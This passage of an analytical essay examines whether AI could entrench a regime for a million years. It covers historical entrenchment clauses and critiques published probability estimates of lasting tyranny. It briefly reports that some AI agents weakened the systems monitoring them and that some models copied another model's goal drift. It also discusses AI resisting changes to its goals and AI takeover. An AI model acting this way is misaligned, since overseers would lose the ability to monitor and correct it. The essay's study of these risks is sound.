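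A ruler could avoid the nobleman's sacrifice by making a system that only he can change. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this when they describe institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions. His generals, subjects and rivals could change nothing, but he could still legalise trade during a famine. Such a system would satisfy most of the motives above, so most rulers would probably choose it.

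Keeping the power to change the system is risky for a ruler. It gives his enemies a reason to kidnap, threaten or deceive him, and giving up that power would remove the reason. Foreign governments might also refuse to rely on a treaty that he could rewrite. He could reduce these risks without giving up the power entirely, for example by having the AI act on a major change only if he repeated the order a year later.

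The ruler would also have to give the AI the right goal. An AI whose goal is to obey his current orders has no reason to resist when he changes them. But Omohundro's argument implies that an AI whose goal is to keep private trade illegal has a reason to stop anyone, including the ruler, from changing that goal. Engineers who confused the two goals could accidentally leave a ruler unable to change his own regime.

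An immortal ruler who kept the power to change the regime's goals could still shut the public out for a million years, but the goals would be fixed only if he couldn't change them either.

### Earlier attempts to bind the future

People have often tried to control the future without AI. The Nazis, for example, meant their Reich to last a thousand years, but it lasted 12.

Lawmakers have tried to lock in their goals with constitutional clauses that nobody may amend. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its division into federal states, and both protections are still in force. Other attempts have failed. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, put collective ownership of the main means of production beyond amendment, but in 1989 parliament amended the list of protected principles to remove it. The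 Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one term and forbade any change to the limit, but the Supreme Court set the limit aside in 2015, and the sitting president won a second term two years later. In 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently protected slavery from federal interference, but too few states ratified it, and another amendment abolished slavery in 1865.

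Private people do much the same with their property. In an article on the economic power of the dead, Lam says that carrying out their wishes ties up trillions of dollars in the United States. A person can leave money to grandchildren on condition that they marry within a faith, or to a school on condition that it bears the donor's name forever. Lam contrasts this with politics, where Thomas Paine and Thomas Jefferson denied that the dead should have any power over the living.

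Even these arrangements tend to change when their purpose becomes outdated. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left money to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young craftsmen over 200 years. The funds lasted the full term and grew to several million dollars, but craftsmen largely stopped borrowing, and the trustees found other uses for the money. The merchant Stephen Girard, who died in 1831, left a fortune for a school in Philadelphia for poor, white, fatherless boys. The school admitted its first black pupils in 1968, after long litigation, and girls in 1984.

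In most of these cases the founder's words survived, but the people in charge of enforcing them no longer agreed with him or no longer found his instructions useful. AI enforcers with fixed goals would remove that weakness, so the failures are poor evidence that an AI-enforced clause would fail. They are better evidence about motives, since they show that people with power or money often want to bind their successors after they are gone but seldom bind themselves.

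### What sort of person would be choosing?

In his *Better Futures* series, MacAskill (2025) argues that would-be world dictators are more likely than other people to have "dark tetrad" traits. These are sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). He therefore thinks a dictator would be more likely than an average person in the same position to do something extremely bad, such as torturing enemies for entertainment.

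The evidence he cites is thin: a *Scientific American* blog post and a web article from 2020, both about the psychology of dictators. But the claim is plausible, because someone who enjoys dominating people and feels little guilt has fewer reasons not to seize power. However, psychologists can rarely examine a dictator in person, and absolute power may produce some of these traits in people who didn't already have them. Also, even if a trait makes people much more likely to become dictators, most dictators could still lack it. If 1% of people were sadists, and sadists were ten times as likely as others to become dictators, only about 9% of dictators would be sadists.

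Bad character makes only some kinds of lock-in more likely. A narcissist might be eager to rule for ever, but he would be especially unwilling to build a system that ignored his orders. He would be more likely to keep everyone else out of power permanently than to fix his own goals. Even if he stayed free to change his goals, he might not improve them. MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator need never hear an opposing argument.

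### Using the same tools to protect rights

A decent government could also want to make some things permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest basic human rights, and say that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values. They think an institution might be good if it resisted every source of change except those its members endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. MacAskill recommends requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. AI soldiers built this way would protect an elected government from its own president through the same kind of fixed loyalty that a dictator would want.

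The founders would still have to decide which goals take priority when they conflict. *AGI and Lock-in* imagines an institution that wants to stay in power, do what its people want, and avoid interfering with their beliefs. If a new technology led the people to want a different institution, the existing one could no longer do all three. Founders who cared about democracy would have to make sure in advance that it would give up power rather than ignore what its people want or interfere with their beliefs.

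MacAskill also proposes making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, because he thinks committing to any particular vision of the future today would be a great mistake. End dates alone have a poor record. The 1933 law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament was due to expire after four years, but his regime extended it three times. AI enforcers could make an end date more credible by refusing to serve the arrangement after that date, even if the people in charge wanted to continue. Leaders who wanted emergency powers only for a dangerous few decades would lose little by agreeing to such a limit.

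## How probable is such a regime, according to those who have estimated it?

Few writers have estimated the probability that a regime will keep power permanently. Their estimates range from about 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 20, but they refer to different events over different periods, and none is for a regime that lasts a million years.

Caplan's 2008 estimate is the highest. Clare's estimate, in his 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, centers on AI, and he raised it about a hundredfold after feedback from readers. One reader, David Althaus, who had co-written a report on the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, thought a related outcome was much more likely than Clare's first figure suggested. Finnveden and colleagues and MacAskill have also published estimates, but not of the chance that a lasting tyranny arises.

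| Author and date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | A totalitarian world government arises and lasts at least 1,000 years | Arises within 1,000 years | 5% |
| *AGI and Lock-in*, web version of October 2023 | A society stable for trillions of years is possible, leaving aliens aside | None | More likely than not, and at least 20% |
| Clare, 2024, first version | A totalitarian state gains a decisive edge from AI and entrenches its rule for ever | None | About 1 in 30,000 |
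| Clare for 80,000 Hours, revised | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | Roughly the next century | About 1 in 330 |
| Althaus, commenting on Clare's first version | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of the universe indefinitely and causes vast suffering | None | Perhaps more than 1% |
| MacAskill for Forethought, 2025 | The expected variance in the value of the future falls | This century | Falls by about a third |

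### Caplan's 5%

Caplan also said how his estimate would change if he knew more about the next thousand years:

- 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall;
- 25% if it falls to one;
- 3% if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and people keep their reproductive freedom;
- 10% if the same screening comes with extensive government regulation.

A world government would leave roughly one country, so nearly all of Caplan's 5% must come from the case where the number of countries falls to one. He gave a 25% chance that a single world state would be totalitarian and last, so the 5% implies about a 20% chance that one forms within a thousand years. Someone who accepts the 25% but thinks a world state twice as likely would double his estimate.

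Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% a century, close to Clare's revised figure. But the two men reached their numbers differently, and Caplan mentioned AI only in a footnote. In August 2008 he wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that anyone who feared for their own future because of his chapter was taking him too seriously.

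If the 5% estimate is right, the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last a million years is at most 5%, because any government that lasts a million years also lasts a thousand. The chance could be far lower. If a government that had lasted a thousand years had only an even chance of surviving each further thousand, it would almost certainly not reach a million.

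### Numbers that are not forecasts of a regime

*AGI and Lock-in* estimates the probability that such a regime could exist, not that one will. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for trillions of years if it met no aliens. They say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%, which seems to be a minimum for cautious readers. They are more confident that a society could be stable for millions of years on Earth, but give no number.

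MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average, to shrink by about a third this century. This does not imply a one in three chance of lock-in, because variance can also shrink without lock-in. Suppose the future will turn out either well or badly, with even odds today. The expected variance would fall by a third if there were a one in three chance that this century settled the outcome, and the odds otherwise stayed even. It would fall just as much if the century settled nothing but shifted the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction.

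MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction and AI takeover. These include settling space and creating AI-enforced institutions, which could make the future better or worse.

### Clare's calculation

Clare multiplied three probabilities in each version of his estimate. The table labels them "possibility", "attempt" and "success", although their exact meanings changed between versions. The last column shows what the revised total would be if one probability were 100% and the other two stayed the same.

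| Factor | First version | Revised version | Increase | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 10%: someone invents AI that gives its controller a decisive edge | 25%: technology makes entrenchment possible | 2.5 times | 1 in 80 |
| Attempt | 3%: a totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to entrench its rule | 8.3 times | 1 in 80 |
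| Success | 1%: the state entrenches its rule for ever | 5%: the leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule | 5 times | 1 in 16 |
| Product | 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000 | 0.31%, or 1 in 320 | 104 times | |

(Clare's published figures, 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 330, differ slightly because of rounding.)

The attempt factor rose the most, but its definition also changed the most. The first version required a totalitarian state, while the revised version counts any leader or group that tries to entrench its rule. Clare could therefore have raised this number without becoming more pessimistic about totalitarian states.

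The rise in the success factor from 1% to 5% is more surprising. In the first version, the state already had a decisive advantage and only had to entrench itself. In the revised version, the ruler must also gain the advantage, which should make success less likely. So the chance of entrenchment for a ruler who already has the advantage must have risen at least fivefold. If Clare thought a ruler who tried had a 10% chance of gaining the advantage, the chance of entrenchment after that would have to be 50%. However, the revised wording no longer says that the rule must last for ever, which may explain part of the rise.

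Doubling any factor doubles the total, but the success factor has the most room to rise because it is the smallest. Clare says he is quite uncertain about all three factors. If each could be three times too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from about 1 in 8,600 to 1 in 12.

His verbal summaries leave out much of this uncertainty. In *Why Orwell would hate AI*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter from August 2024, he called the chance "much less than 1%". He added that others had put it as high as 5%, presumably meaning Caplan, whose estimate allows ten times as long for the regime to arise.

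### Do the factors depend on one another?

Multiplying the factors is correct even if they are related, as long as each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. The success factor, for example, should be the chance of success in worlds where entrenchment is possible and someone attempts it. It is easy to average over all worlds by mistake, which makes the total too low.

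Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be explosive or slow. In the explosive case, there is a 45% chance that entrenchment becomes possible and a 9% chance that an attempt succeeds. In the slow case, the chances are 5% and 1%. The averages are 25% and 5%, the same as Clare's estimates. But if the chance of an attempt is 25% in both cases, the overall risk is about 1 in 195, not 1 in 320, because entrenchment is more likely to be possible in the explosive case, where an attempt is also more likely to succeed.

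The 25% chance of an attempt looks low. Clare's profile says that about half of the world's countries, or roughly 90, are autocracies. If they decided independently, a 25% chance of at least one attempt would mean only about a 0.3% chance per autocracy in a century. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that somebody would try to control the future once it became possible, because rulers have so often tried to hold on to power or entrench an ideology. If the chance of an attempt were 90%, Clare's total would be about 1 in 89.

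That change could overstate the risk, since many of the extra attempts would come from weak governments with little chance of success. But rulers might also wait until they expected to win, which would make actual attempts more likely to succeed than an attempt by a typical ruler.

### Several routes to the same outcome

Clare describes four ways stable totalitarianism could arise. One government could use AI to dominate the world, international institutions could slowly turn totalitarian, a leader could use AI to overthrow a democracy, or a regime could entrench itself in one large country. He doesn't calculate a separate probability for each.

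If the technology existed, and each route independently had a 25% chance of being attempted and a 5% chance of success if attempted, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 4.9%. Multiplying by the 25% chance that the technology exists gives about 1 in 82. But this counts some events twice, because a leader who overthrew a democracy might then use its army to dominate the world.

Clare's product of probabilities also seems to leave out regimes that seek to control only their own country. Its success factor appears to require a decisive advantage over foreign rivals, which a regime doesn't need to control its own people. Such regimes need a separate estimate, because permanent control of one country is a different outcome from control of the world.

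### What is missing for a million years

Clare's profile defines stable totalitarianism as lasting "many millennia, or even in perpetuity" in one place, and "centuries or millennia" in another. A regime that fell after 500 years might count under the looser definition.

To estimate the probability that such a regime arises and lasts a million years, we would have to multiply his total by the chance that an entrenched regime lasts that long. The result is 1 in 3,200 if that chance is 10%, and about 1 in 360 if it is 90%. None of these authors has published an estimate of that chance, although it depends on most of what the argument is about, including whether AI systems would keep their goals.

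The result would still cover only totalitarian regimes. Caplan's and Clare's estimates exclude a million-year democracy with an AI-enforced constitution, and perhaps also MacAskill's dictatorship over subjects designed to approve of it. The chance that some regime lasts a million years could therefore be higher than either estimate.

### What did the critics object to?

Althaus agreed with Clare that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all, or even most, of humanity's future, but disagreed about how likely one was to control a smaller share. Clare expects other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower, but Althaus pointed out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to now. He estimated that autocracies produce about 20% to 25% of the world's output. On a naive extrapolation,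 they would control a similar share of the future if none of them reformed.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that none would reform. If an autocracy had only a 0.1% chance of reforming each year, its chance of going a thousand years without reform would be about 37%, but its chance of going ten thousand would be only about one in 22,000. Althaus might reply that fanatics with advanced AI would be different. He worried that people who regard doubt as evil would use AI to make the world fit their beliefs and would never reconsider them. That is a plausible motive for lock-in, but he didn't derive his figure of perhaps more than 1% from it, and he said he hadn't thought much about the probability.

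Another reader called 1 in 30,000 far too low, asking whether the regime might start as a democracy or a company, and what justified giving lasting entrenchment only a 1% chance. Clare's revised version addresses the first question by allowing any leader or group to make the attempt. On the second, he explains why success would be difficult, but not why the chance should be 5% in particular.

Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point in his case for the "most important century" and gave no probability for it. To illustrate why this century might matter, he imagined three equally likely futures: governments lock in whatever they choose, military competition pushes societies towards a predictable result, or the future stays open. He did not mean this as an estimate that lock-in has a one in three chance. He thought much of his wider case would hold even if lock-in were impossible.

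### Newer figures

80,000 Hours, which published Clare's estimate, has since replaced stable totalitarianism on its list of pressing problems with a profile on AI-enabled power grabs. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains that the organisation wanted to concentrate on the scenarios it considered most likely to be severe and urgent, including some that might not amount to totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours said it was not sure how likely such power grabs were. Clare's page remains online with the revised calculation.

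80,000 Hours' newer profile, *Extreme power concentration* by Rose Hadshar, considers a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. It calls the probability "high enough to be very concerning" but "far from guaranteed", and gives no number. A totalitarian regime that dominated the world would normally be a case of extreme power concentration, so such concentration should be at least as likely as the global version of Clare's event, and possibly much more likely.

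80,000 Hours now ranks this problem second on its list, after the danger that AI systems will seize power themselves. The ranking also depends on how neglected and how solvable each problem is, so it doesn't show that the organisation thinks a lasting tyranny has become more likely.

Hadshar's profile cites forecasts about some of what such a regime would need. In a survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 50% date for the full automation of human labour was 2116. Slow adoption might explain part of the 69-year gap, but its size also suggests that the answers depend heavily on the question's wording. The median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous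 lethal weapon by 2030.

None of these forecasts is about how long a regime would last. Forecasters can check within a few years whether an army has autonomous weapons, but they have no past results to learn from when predicting whether a regime will last a million years.

### What has AI progress since 2024 changed?

AI has advanced quickly since Clare wrote his profile, which makes his 25% estimate for technical possibility look low. AI systems now carry out long tasks with little help and do a growing share of AI research. This makes it more likely that AI will be able to do the work of soldiers and officials within a century.

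The forecasts that MacAskill cited in 2025 gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI would more likely than not make very long stability possible. Multiplying 90% by 50% gives a 45% chance that entrenchment becomes possible, which would raise Clare's total to about 1 in 180. Even if that chance were 100%, the total would be only 1 in 80 unless another factor also rose.

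Progress in AI's abilities doesn't show that a regime could trust its AI for a million years, and the evidence on whether it could is mixed. Newer models resisted goal drift well in the investment experiment, but some of them copied the drift of another model. OpenAI's agents have also weakened the systems that monitored them.

The chance that someone attempts lock-in depends more on who controls the AI and what they want. Better AI could tempt more rulers to try by making an attempt easier and safer. But 80,000 Hours notes that fear of misaligned AI could deter people who want to seize power, because the AI might turn on them. If developers solved misalignment, they would remove that deterrent.

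The chance of success depends on how far ahead of everyone else a ruler is. If self-improving AI gave one country a large and lasting lead, the chance could be well above 5%. If the major powers all got similar systems within months of one another, each might be able to entrench itself at home, but none would find it easier to dominate the rest.
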